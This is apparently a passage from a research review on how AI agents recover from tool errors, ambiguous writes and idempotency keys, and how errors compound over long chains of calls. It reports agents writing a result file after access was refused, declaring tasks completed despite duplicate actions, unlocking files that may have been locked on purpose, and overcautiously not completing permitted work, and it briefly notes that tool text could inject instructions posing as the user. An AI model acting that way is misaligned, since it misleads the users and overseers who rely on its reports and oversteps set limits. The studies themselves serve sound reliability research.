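Chen, Nguyen and colleagues then gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, notes on which errors usually clear, which tools can replace each other and when to give up. Its success rate on tasks with tool faults rose from 20.1% to 36.9%. The notes helped most with reported errors, since advice on recovery is of little use to an agent that doesn't know anything has gone wrong. Success rose from 6.2% to 31.2% in tasks with server errors, but fell from 33.8% to 29.2% in tasks where a tool returned false facts.

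In these results, reported errors appear more harmful than unreported ones, since the model without notes succeeded far less often after server errors than after false facts. This is probably because a server error stopped the call from taking effect, whereas a false fact changed only what the agent read afterwards. As in Kraishan's experiment, a score based on completed actions can make unreported errors look less serious than they are for a user who relies on what the agent says.

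Training can reduce one kind of error in an agent while increasing another. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) examined 808 cases in which a model failed after a temporary error. In 428 of them, the model made a wrong call, typically to the same tool with slightly changed arguments. In the other 380, it made no call and often told the user to try again later. A version trained in deliberately varied environments failed in 702 cases. It made no call in about 240 of these, but it made a wrong call in about 462, more than the original model.

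The right response to an error sometimes depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented their agents from changing file permissions. When they allowed it, DeepSeek-V4 unlocked the blocked files, and its share of correct answers after permission errors rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Unlocking a file counts as recovery in the benchmark, but on a company's system somebody may have locked it on purpose.

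### Where the error message appears

An agent normally receives an error inside the tool's result. Woo and colleagues tested whether agents act differently when the harness presents the same error elsewhere. They ran 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters through three kinds of simulated failure: temporary errors, where the agent should repeat the call; correctable errors, where it should change an argument; and permanent errors, such as a denied permission, where it should stop.

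When a temporary error appeared in the tool result, five of the first six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers instead removed the failed call from the conversation and described it in a note added to the user's message, the same five models responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors almost every time.

However, the change made some models keep calling the tool after a permanent error. Even with the added sentence "Do not call any tool again.", Llama-3.1-8B still stopped in 0 of 60 cases. It stopped in 59 of 60 when the note came in a new user message after the failed call. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary tool result, 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and 100% when the failed call stayed and the note followed in a new message.

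This last arrangement did best overall, though not for every model. The researchers tried it at 30 points in real coding sessions, each with three kinds of error. For the two Qwen3.6 models they tested, the share of correct actions rose from about 21% and 23% to 55.6% and 57.8%. Part of that gain comes from a sentence of advice in the note, for instance that retrying should work. Most models still did better when the same advice came in a user message than when it came in the tool result.

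On ToolMaze's error messages, the method raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks, but the measure of recovery there was noisy and could easily hide a small effect. The program that writes the notes has to infer the kind of error from its wording, and it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's error messages. An alternative that was given the kind of every injected fault did 17 to 19 points better, even though it left its advice in the tool result. Tool builders may therefore help agents more by stating clearly whether an error is temporary than by worrying about where the message appears.

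The method is dangerous if it advises the agent to repeat a call that may already have moved money. The note also copies text from a tool into a user message, so a malicious tool could give the agent instructions that seem to come from the user. Woo and colleagues did not test either risk, and they did not use any of the strongest models of 2026.

### Telling the user

When an agent can't recover from an error, the harm that follows depends on its final message. In PlanBench-XL, GPT-5.4 ended 77.3% of its failed runs by saying that it couldn't determine the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a wrong value in 58.8% of its failures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without reaching an answer in 90.8%. These patterns changed little when some of the tools were blocked. PlanBench-XL treats GPT-5.4's behavior as a planning failure, since every task was solvable and the prompt said so, but for a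 shop with a waiting customer, admitting failure is still better than giving a confident wrong answer.

An agent may also hide a failure it has seen. In a small test by Woo and colleagues, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and check it with tests. When the service refused access, the agent could not produce a genuine result. With ordinary error messages, it still wrote a result file in 33% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B. When the error was repeated in a new user message, along with advice to tell the user, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. Each model was tested on only six tasks, so the percentages are rough.

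## Actions whose outcome is unknown

Suppose the support agent requests the $25 refund with the correct amount, and the tool returns a timeout. The request may have failed on the way, the payment company may have made the refund but its reply got lost, or the request may still be in a queue and about to take effect. This is an ambiguous write, meaning the caller tried to change something and cannot tell whether the change happened. The customer may get $50 if the agent sends the request again, or nothing if it stops.

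Software engineers have long addressed this problem with the idempotency key, a label sent with a request so that it takes effect only once even if it is repeated. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) work out what each response leads to when the agent has checked once and found nothing. For the refund, the table shows how many refunds exist in the end.

| Agent's response | First request failed for good | First request still on its way | First request succeeded but isn't visible yet |
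|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with no key or a different one | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A retry seems justified only if the original idempotency key protects it, or if the agent has proof that the first request ended without effect and can't take effect later. A search that finds nothing isn't such proof. A retry that meets neither condition can still turn out well, but only by luck.

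An agent can't always determine an action's outcome by checking more records. *FinalityBench* (2026) contains 45 pairs of payment cases. In each pair, four systems show the same information for both payments at the moment of decision, and an authoritative status check returns "unknown". One payment later settles, and the other fails permanently.

### A careful check that fails

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, by Jiapeng Li of Microsoft, introduces LIMBO, a simulated environment for testing how agents handle ambiguous writes. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release with a single post on each of two platforms, one of them LinkedIn, then open a ticket and send an email. With the LinkedIn post, it went as follows:

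1. The agent publishes the post and gets a timeout. The request is still on its way.
2. The agent lists the recent LinkedIn posts and doesn't find the announcement.
3. It publishes the post again, and this call succeeds.
4. It lists the posts once more, opens the ticket, sends the email and reports the task as completed.

The first request also takes effect ninety seconds after the agent sent it, so the announcement appears twice. The agent's check was accurate at the time but came too early. In the same situation, GPT-6 Astra contacted the simulated on-call operator instead of publishing again, and the announcement appeared only once.

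### Why checking can't guarantee a single effect

Li proves that when a write accepts no key and has a new effect each time it runs, an agent can't solve this problem by checking more carefully.

1. Imagine two situations. In the first, the request is lost and never takes effect. In the second, it takes effect after a delay $\delta$.
2. Until that delay is over, the agent gets the same timeout and the same empty search results in both situations.
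3. Suppose the agent follows a rule that always completes the task in the first situation within some time $T$. The only way to complete it is to send the request again, so the agent does this by time $T$.
4. Now let the delay in the second situation be longer than $T$. The agent has received exactly the same information, so it sends the request again here too. The first request then takes effect as well, and there are two effects.

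To ensure that a post is always published within ten minutes, an agent must resend its request if the first one hasn't arrived by then. If the first request then arrives after eleven minutes, the post will be published twice. A more capable model has the same problem, because the information it needs doesn't exist yet when it has to decide whether to resend.

The agent can avoid the duplicate if it knows a limit $\Delta$ on how long a request can stay on its way. It then waits for $\Delta$, plus the time $\lambda$ that a change takes to become visible, and checks after

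$$\Delta + \lambda$$

has passed since it sent the request. According to Li, few programming interfaces document such a limit.

The proof also assumes that checks reveal only completed changes. If the service also reported which requests it was still processing, the agent could tell the two situations apart, at least after the request had reached the service.

### Why a key can

Idempotency keys can be proved to work if the agent attaches a key to its first request and resends the request with the same key until the service confirms it.

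1. The service acts on each key at most once, so all the copies together have at most one effect, in whatever order they arrive.
2. The agent continues until it gets a confirmation, so there is at least one effect.

If the LinkedIn tool had accepted idempotency keys, the second request would have published the post, and the service would have ignored the first request when it arrived later. In another run, Claude Opus 5.5 posted to Mastodon, whose simulated tool does accept these keys. After a timeout, it sent the post again with the key `lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon`, without checking whether the first attempt had succeeded, and only one post appeared.

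This works only if the first request also includes the key, since a key added later can't protect a request sent without one. The service must also store the key for as long as the agent might retry; RetryBench's simulated services guarantee 24 hours.

The service must also reserve the key as soon as the first request arrives. Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, simulated a service that only checks whether a completed request has used the key. The first request can pass this check and wait while a retry with the same key also passes and takes effect. The first request then takes effect without another check, so the action happens twice. Retinraj examined all 25,209 sequences of up to four calls in this simulation. Retrying with the original key led to duplicates in 4,110 of them, but in none when the service reserved the key on arrival. These counts show that the failure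 is possible but don't measure how likely it is.

### The LIMBO experiment

LIMBO simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Its twelve types of task are ordinary office work, such as charging customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance team. Each instruction ends by asking that every action happen exactly once. In each test run, the environment causes one of twelve faults at a chosen call. Some are timeouts, where the request may be lost, completed or still on its way. Others include a server error after the action succeeded, a batch that stops halfway, and a request that the network delivers twice.

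LIMBO records every effect and grades the agent against this record. A duplicate charge counts against the agent even if it later refunds the customer.

Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models. Most used a minimal harness, and some used one of three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The table shows how often seven of the models caused a duplicate in the minimal harness.

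| Model | A check could reveal the outcome | Request still on its way | Request arrived twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

The six models that Li classes as frontier models caused a duplicate in 0.5% of cases when the action had succeeded but the reply was lost, and in 8% after a misleading server error. In both situations, a check could have shown whether the action had succeeded. The models caused duplicates in 56% of cases when the request was still on its way and in 74% when it arrived twice.

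When the request really had failed, agents completed the task in 99% of cases and caused duplicates in 0.6%, so they weren't simply too eager to retry.

The 74% mostly reflects how many of the tested writes accepted no key and weren't harmless to repeat, so it is weak evidence about the models. When a request arrives twice, the agent gets no error to react to, and only a key sent in advance can help. In LIMBO, only two of the eleven kinds of write that have a new effect each time accept a key. Li believes that many real interfaces accept keys for even fewer, but gives no count.

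These percentages apply only to runs in which the fault happened, and Li chose how often it did. They don't show how often deployed agents cause duplicates, which also depends on how often real requests time out or arrive late. The services were simulated too, and a late request always took 90 seconds in the main experiment. A real payment system might be faster, slower or less predictable. The two proofs don't depend on these choices.

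### What a better model can fix

When a check can reveal the outcome, better models largely avoid duplicates. GPT-4.1 caused them in 83% of these cases, while the best models almost never did because they checked before resending the request. For these faults, differences between models account for 53% of the variation in duplicates that Li's analysis explains, and differences between tools account for 30%. For requests that were late or arrived twice, the tool accounts for 81% and the model for only 8%. Li split the faults this way after collecting the data, so these percentages are exploratory, although the proof gives a good reason for the split. The analysis planned in advance combined all the faults and attributed 9% to the model and 36% to the tool.

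A program can do the checking for a weaker model. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes one that intercepts a failed call, checks whether the action has already happened, and retries only if it hasn't. In tests with Gemini Flash-Lite at the highest fault level, it reduced duplicates from 72% to 20% of runs on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. However, the comparison agent had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so the benefit for an ordinary agent may be much smaller. When Li added a similar program to GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, their results barely changed because both models already checked.

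When a request is late, the rate of duplicates still depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra caused duplicates in 25% of these cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%. Agents can avoid a duplicate by not resending the request, and those that did so got the right result in 99% of 84 episodes. But then someone else has to establish what happened, or the outcome stays uncertain. No model can guarantee both that the work gets done and that it happens only once.

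A model may also be cautious in one test and not in another. In a RetryBench side experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol made a single decision after a timeout and chose not to retry in all 128 cases. In LIMBO, where it could take up to 40 steps, the same model caused duplicates in 65% of the late-request cases. The tasks and settings differed, but a model that treats the outcome as unknown at one step can still resend the request at a later one.

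Frontier models caused fewer duplicates with tools that offered no way to check whether an action had gone through. The duplicate rate was 13% for these tools, 28% when the agent could check up-to-date records, and 31% when the records lagged behind. Without a way to check, agents asked the operator in 87% of cases. When they could check, they usually trusted the result, even though it couldn't show a request that was still on its way.

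Tool descriptions can help by stating how long an action's result may take to appear. Several of LIMBO's descriptions do this, for instance by noting that a sent email can take up to two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. When Li removed these statements, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% on the same tasks. Adding a warning that a call isn't safe to repeat didn't help, and duplicates were at 24%.

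### Waiting

Li also tested a program that holds back a repeated call until a set time after the first, then checks whether the first took effect. The table gives the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once. The times are simulated.

| Method | Delay always 90 seconds | Delay from 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average time per run with varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on their own | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
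| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Every tool accepts keys | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Every tool accepts keys, and a program adds missing ones | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

When the delay was short and known, waiting did slightly better than keys, and a two-minute wait was enough for 99%. If delays vary widely, waiting is slow and still unreliable, because even an hour covered only 82% of the delays in the test. A program given the exact arrival time of each late request reached 99% but averaged 19.5 minutes per run. The exact figures depend on the range of delays Li chose.

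Agents that decided on their own to wait did no better. All 123 that waited at least a minute before resending a late request caused a duplicate. Almost all of these cases involved tools with lagging records. The agents waited for the lag stated in the tool's description, counting from the timeout. But the lag begins only when the request takes effect, and the agents could not know when that would be.

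### Automatic retries

Many programs repeat a failed request without involving the model. Li tested a common form of this, in which the program repeats a call up to three times after a timeout, a server error or a rate-limit message. With these retries, the share of runs with exactly the right effects fell from 72% to 50%. If an action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the program repeated the action before the model learned of the problem.

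When calls were repeated only after a message to slow down or a "temporarily unavailable" error, every model's score stayed within one point of its original. In LIMBO, both responses always mean that the service did nothing. A developer would have to confirm that this is also true of a real service.

Common agent software can retry failed tools automatically. Woo and colleagues mention a plugin for Google's agent development kit that retries a failed tool up to three times, and the LangChain framework offers a retry component. Amazon Web Services has a software kit for long-running workflows that reruns interrupted steps by default. According to its documentation, the code inside such a step must be safe to run more than once. Developers can set each attempt to run at most once, but a separate retry rule can still repeat the whole step.

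MCP's latest revision creates a similar risk. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that if the connection breaks while a server is responding, the request is lost, and the agent's software must send it again with a new request ID. If the server has already made a refund, it can't recognize the repeated request by its ID. None of the listed changes adds a standard idempotency key, so a tool's author has to provide one as an ordinary parameter.

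### Asking a person

LIMBO's simulated operator can look up what really happened and answers truthfully after 15 minutes, which is the best case for asking a person. A real colleague might check the same lagging records as the agent, or look after 15 minutes and miss a request that arrives after an hour. The duplicate rate was 26% in a test where the operator never replied and 28% when the operator did. Agents therefore didn't retry recklessly when they got no reply, but the operator's help made little difference overall, probably because agents that could check for themselves seldom asked.

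A safety program can make an agent less likely to ask the operator. One of Li's programs notified the agent that it would check before allowing any identical retry. With this program, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of late-request cases instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The program's check was no better than the agent's own check at detecting a late request. Li suggests that such a program should report that the outcome is unknown without assuring the agent that it will be resolved.

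### Keys on every write

In a further experiment, Li's only changes were to let every write that isn't already safe to repeat accept an idempotency key and to add this to the tool descriptions. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. They fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for requests that arrived twice. The production harnesses made little difference. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the duplicate rate in the four harnesses was 35% to 37% with the original tools and 0% once every tool accepted keys.

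The remaining duplicates came from misused keys. In 432 cases, the agent resent a late request with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these produced duplicates. In two cases, the agent invented a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both failed. A program that added missing keys still left duplicates in 7% of late-request cases. Li therefore recommends that the harness keep one key for each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

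A misleading label can also make an agent use the wrong key. In one RetryBench experiment, the prompt gave GPT-5.6 Luna the original key and explained the rules, but also mentioned a second key that offered no protection. When the second key was labeled "Alternative key string", the model retried with the original key in 39 of 40 cases. When the label was "Candidate recovery key", the model retried with the original key in only 10 cases and with the useless key in 11. Two stronger models from the same family, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, always chose correctly. An agent could come across a second key like this in a log or an example.

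The harness needs a rule for making keys. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends deriving the key from the operation's inputs, so that a retry produces the same key. For the refund tool, the inputs must identify the particular return. If the key depended only on the charge and the amount, a customer who returned two $25 items from the same order would get only one refund, because the second request would look like a retry.

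Keys helped less in other tests. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* cites two studies from 2026. In one, by Sun, five models retried blindly about half the time after a timeout unless they had a status check or a stable key. The other, IdempotencyBench, used scripted agents and found that keys prevent duplicates only if they stay the same across retries. In *UndoBench* (2026), an idempotency method lowered the duplicate rate only from 53% to 45%. These rates alone don't show whether the agents misused the keys or the services failed to honor them.

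In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) examined recovery rules without a language model, in 42 scenarios where the agent's permission could also change before the retry. Retrying with a stable key gave the right result in 31. A method that kept a record of earlier attempts and reconciled it with the service gave the right result in all 42, though in six the right result was to leave the outcome marked as unknown. A key can prevent a second refund, but the agent can't use it to find out whether a manager has cancelled the refund in the meantime.

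Some services offer no keys but have other ways to prevent or detect duplicates. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, publishing the same version of a software package twice causes an error instead of a duplicate. For a pull request, which proposes a change to a program's code, the slides suggest including a marker that the agent can search for later. The marker makes a check more reliable, but it can't stop a late request, so the first proof still applies.

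### Undone work and unreported duplicates

An instruction to avoid duplicates can make an agent too cautious. Retinraj asked agents for "exactly one" invoice, ticket or payment after a first attempt had timed out. In 576 runs, the first attempt had not taken effect, so the agent needed to try again. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna completed the task in only 39 of these runs. They seem to have taken "exactly one" to mean one attempt. When the instruction explained that the phrase referred to the final effect and described how to retry safely, they completed all 576. In a separate experiment, the explanation alone raised completed tasks from 10 to 276 out of 288.

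LIMBO also instructed its agents that every action should happen exactly once, yet they nearly always completed the task when the first request had failed. Without this instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% when a check could reveal the outcome, mostly among weaker models, and from 58% to 71% when the request was late. An instruction such as "the customer should end up with one $25 refund, even if this takes several attempts" would avoid the ambiguity in Retinraj's wording.

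A duplicate is also hard to discover afterwards. In LIMBO's main experiment, 1,279 episodes produced at least one duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed. In 80% it also left the list of uncertain operations empty, although its instructions asked for such a list. Judging by the number of tests, in roughly a third of the episodes a request arrived twice without any error, so the agent had no reason for doubt. But even if all of those agents reported success, more than four-fifths of the others did too, despite having received a timeout or an error. The harness records these errors and could itself add the affected calls to the final report, so that someone knows to check the customer's account.

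## Why errors compound over a chain of calls

Even a simple refund takes several calls: the agent has to find the customer, the order and the charge, send the money, write to the customer and close the ticket. An agent that gets each call right 95% of the time will still fail many tasks, because a mistake in any call can spoil the result. The failure rate depends on the number of calls and on whether mistakes tend to occur in the same runs.

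### The basic model

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps and any mistake ruins it. The agent does each step correctly with probability $p$, its per-step accuracy, regardless of what happened before. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

With $p = 0.95$ and 20 steps, the agent succeeds 36% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to get the number of steps $H_s$ that an agent can complete with a success rate of $s$:

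$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Per-step accuracy | Success over 20 steps | Steps until half of runs have failed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

Raising the success rate per call from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change the score on a test of single calls, but it lets the agent make ten times as many calls, on average, before a mistake. By the same calculation, an agent could make only about one mistake in 2,000 calls if it is to complete 99% of 20-step tasks.

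### Adding recovery

Agents repair some of their mistakes. If an agent notices a fraction $d$ of its errors and repairs a fraction $r$ of those it notices, its effective accuracy is

$$p' = p + (1 - p)\,d\,r$$

With $p = 0.95$, $r = 0.8$ and 20 steps, an agent that notices 90% of its errors has an effective per-step accuracy of 98.6% and completes about 75% of tasks. If it notices only 30%, its accuracy falls to 96.2% and it completes about 46%. These numbers are illustrative. For comparison, Kraishan's agents reacted to roughly 88% of reported errors and 44% of unreported ones, after allowing for false alarms.

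In this example, raising the detection rate from 30% to 90% cuts the share of steps with an unrepaired error from 3.8% to 1.4%. Without better detection, the model would have to make 63% fewer mistakes to achieve the same result, so clear error messages can help as much as a considerably better model.

The formula assumes that the agent repairs an error before any later step relies on it. An error that the agent notices only after ten more calls may have affected all ten.

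Successful runs often contain errors. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs on four benchmarks. The agents ran on models ranging from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5. Between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, depending on the benchmark. Under the basic model this share would be zero. Either the agents corrected these errors or the errors didn't affect the outcome.

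### When errors are not independent

An agent's average accuracy per step doesn't determine how often it completes a task of several steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a two-step task in which a single coin toss decides whether each step succeeds. If both steps succeed only on heads, the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the first succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the task never succeeds. Multiplying the two steps' success rates gives 25%, which is wrong in both cases.

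The same applies to 20 calls with an average accuracy of 95%. In general, success can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 - n(1-p)\big) \;\le\; P(\text{success}) \;\le\; p$$

which here runs from zero to 95%. Misunderstood tools can produce both extremes:

- An agent makes 20 refunds with one tool. In each run it settles on a unit at the start and keeps to it. It picks the wrong unit in 5% of runs and then gets all 20 refunds wrong. The other 95% of runs succeed.
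- An agent calls 20 different tools once each. One of them has a misleading description, and the agent always misuses it. Every run contains exactly one error, so none succeeds.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) instead derives that success falls faster than $p^n$ when errors are positively correlated. The derivation can't be right in general. When one coin flip decides whether both steps succeed, its formula allows at most 29% success, but the true figure is 50%. For two steps that each fail with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of success is $(1-\varepsilon)^2$ plus the covariance of the two errors, so a positive correlation raises it. Success falls below the product when errors are spread over many runs, as in the second example above. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes how accuracy can exceed the product when errors cluster on the same hard cases,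 and fall below it when errors are dispersed or arise in handoffs between agents.

An agent with a false belief about a tool can repeat the same error in many calls. Suppose a task depends on $k$ facts that the tool descriptions leave out, and the agent guesses each one correctly with probability $q$ and never revises its guesses. It then succeeds with probability $q^k$, however many calls it makes. If $q = 0.8$ and $k = 3$, it succeeds about 51% of the time.

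If an agent misunderstands a tool's description, retrying the call repeats the mistake, and restarting the task may not help, because the new run begins with the same description. Some evidence suggests that agents' failures repeat in this way. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites figures from tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which ran each task several times per model. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Some tasks were probably too hard or too easy for the model, so the figure doesn't show how often a misunderstanding caused the failures.

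### How one wrong identifier spreads

An agent can also make a single mistake and then act correctly on the result. Suppose a customer named Anna Meyer asks a shop for a refund on a $25 item, and another customer with the same name bought the same item there.

1. The agent searches for the name, gets two matches and takes the first, `cus_118`. This is the wrong person.
2. It requests the orders of `cus_118` and finds one that includes the $25 item.
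3. It looks up the charge for that order.
4. It refunds 2500 cents on that charge, and the tool returns "succeeded".
5. It emails `cus_118` that the money is on its way.
6. It closes the ticket.

The agent made a bad choice only in the first step. Every later call was correct for the identifier it used, and no tool reported an error. If the agent checks the refund against the charge, the amounts will match, so the check won't reveal the mistake.

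The agent's per-step accuracy in this run depends on how one labels the steps. Sinha and colleagues judge each step by whether it follows correctly from the state before it, which gives five correct steps out of six. Fan and colleagues count every step that depends on an error as wrong until the agent corrects the error, which gives zero out of six. A published per-step accuracy is therefore of little use in the formula $p^n$ unless one knows which labeling method the researchers used.

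In failed runs, between 31.9% and 64.6% of the steps were labeled wrong. Under the labeling rule Fan and colleagues used, a single early mistake that nobody corrects can produce the same percentages, so these figures are not enough to establish their conclusion that failure comes from an accumulation of local mistakes.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a real run in which an early error spread. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up. It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It never got the code or restored the account's name.

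They also examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the task failed, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Restoring the agents' state to just before the error would have been enough to recover in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. A language model annotated the runs. The sample contains only failed runs, so the figures don't show how often agents catch such errors in time.

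### Whether errors cause more errors

In the example of the two customers, the later steps go wrong because they depend on the first. An error might also make an agent more likely to make unrelated errors. Sinha and colleagues tested this in September 2025 with a task that required no planning. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn, the model got one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and gave the new total.

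Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But among those that had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that a language model tends to continue its context in the most likely way, and a history full of mistakes is likely to be followed by more mistakes. Larger models were more accurate after a long, correct history. Some with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, but they too got worse when the history contained errors.

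Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Most current agents use reasoning models, so self-conditioning may matter less for them than for the models in the first test. The study used a different test for the newer and stronger models, measuring how many additions they could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, though all three have since been superseded. These results show how much reasoning helps with long calculations, but they aren't evidence about self-conditioning in those models because the test had no earlier turns.

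Self-conditioning also doesn't lower the success rate in the basic model, where any error ruins the task. A run that contains one error has already failed, so further errors make no difference. The success rate depends on the chance that each step fails when all the earlier ones have succeeded. Self-conditioning does lower the average accuracy over all steps, so putting that average into $p^n$ underestimates the success rate. It does harm when the agent could have repaired the first error, because the agent then has more errors to repair and is less reliable while repairing them.

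The evidence from agents with real tools is mixed. Sinha and colleagues reviewed published examples of failed runs and judged that about 20% to 48%, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, though they note that deciding which steps in such tasks are correct is subjective. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite figures showing that edits by SWE-agent, an older coding agent, succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The gap could mean that one failure makes another more likely, or just that edits that fail the first time tend to be difficult.

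An earlier error can even help an agent recover from a later one. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at runs in which an agent had recovered from one error and then made another. The agent recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type as the first and 47.5% of those of a different type. It may have learned from the first recovery, although some types of error are also easier to recover from than others.

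Sinha and colleagues found that showing the model only its most recent turns reduced self-conditioning. This was safe in their task because the model needed only the latest total. It is riskier when an agent's mistakes have changed something outside its context. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) found that removing the record of an error hurts when its consequences remain. If the agent has refunded the wrong Anna Meyer and the harness deletes those calls from its context, the agent has no reason to look for the payment and reverse it.

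### Tests on longer tasks

If errors were independent and equally likely at each stage, each added stage would remove the same fraction of the remaining successes. With 80% accuracy per stage, the success rate would be 80% after one stage, then 64%, 51% and 41%, with the largest drop at the start. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* when they tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on progressively longer tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success usually held fairly steady for the shorter tasks, then collapsed beyond a certain length. Website and robot tasks reached that point sooner than the other two.

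This collapse fits a limit on planning or memory better than a constant error rate. Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute much of the failure to poor planning and forgotten instructions, based on the judgments of a language model that agreed well with a person on 40 runs. They also found errors that spread to later steps. In one database task, an early table mistakenly included deleted records, which inflated the results of every later analysis that used it. However, they measure length in subtasks, each of which can add one or several actions, so the collapse doesn't show what happened to the accuracy of single calls.

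Other researchers have used the product rule to explain results without testing the rule. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) compared ways of turning plain-language questions about computer code into queries for an analysis tool. With Qwen 2.5 72B, an agent that called tools in a loop got 25.0% of answers right. The same model got 58.3% right when it only had to fill in a structured form, which ordinary code then turned into a query.

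Narasimhan suggests that errors compounded over the agent's steps, but calls this explanation "structural rather than experimentally isolated". The agent took 4.8 steps on average, and Narasimhan calculates that 90% accuracy per step would give about 59% success, far more than the observed 25%. Compounding alone would produce 25% only if accuracy per step were about 75%, and nobody measured that accuracy. There are other explanations. In 8 of 60 runs the agent reached its limit of ten steps without answering, and in others it had the right result but misreported it. The code behind the form had also been written to cover all 20 benchmark tasks. The study used four open models, none of them close to the strongest of 2026.

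The most direct test of the product rule is *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), by employees of Postman, a company that makes software for working with programming interfaces. They generated 13 simulated services with up to 20 subtasks each. In one subtask, a nightly download fails because a login token has expired, and the agent has to renew the token and fetch the current reading. Nineteen models attempted the subtasks separately and as parts of longer chains.

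| Chains of 20 subtasks | Predicted by multiplying subtask rates | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 models | 41.4% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35% | 72.7% |

The models passed 93% of the separate subtasks, but longer chains were harder. If errors were independent, a chain of four subtasks would succeed about 75% of the time at that rate. The agents did about that well on a chain of 20, far better than independent errors would predict.

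Part of the explanation is that the chains were easier than they seem. The grading checks only the final result and the few earlier subtasks it depends on. In successful runs the agents made a median of 14 calls for 20 subtasks, so they must have skipped some. Wan and colleagues also point to correlated competence, meaning that a model that can do one subtask in a chain can usually do the others. The observed rate excludes chains that no model ever passed. With those included, it is 61%, still well above the prediction.

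In 77% of the failed runs in the table, the agent had brought the service into the correct state but then gave the wrong final answer or left something out, so early mistakes that spread weren't the main cause of the failures either.

Still, this is weak evidence about opaque tools, because Wan and colleagues made sure that an agent could learn every requirement from the documentation or an accurate error message. They reasoned that a hidden requirement would reward reckless guessing. Their results therefore show how errors combine when tools are well described, where a shared misunderstanding of a tool could not have arisen in the same way as with opaque tools.

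### A chain of 196 calls

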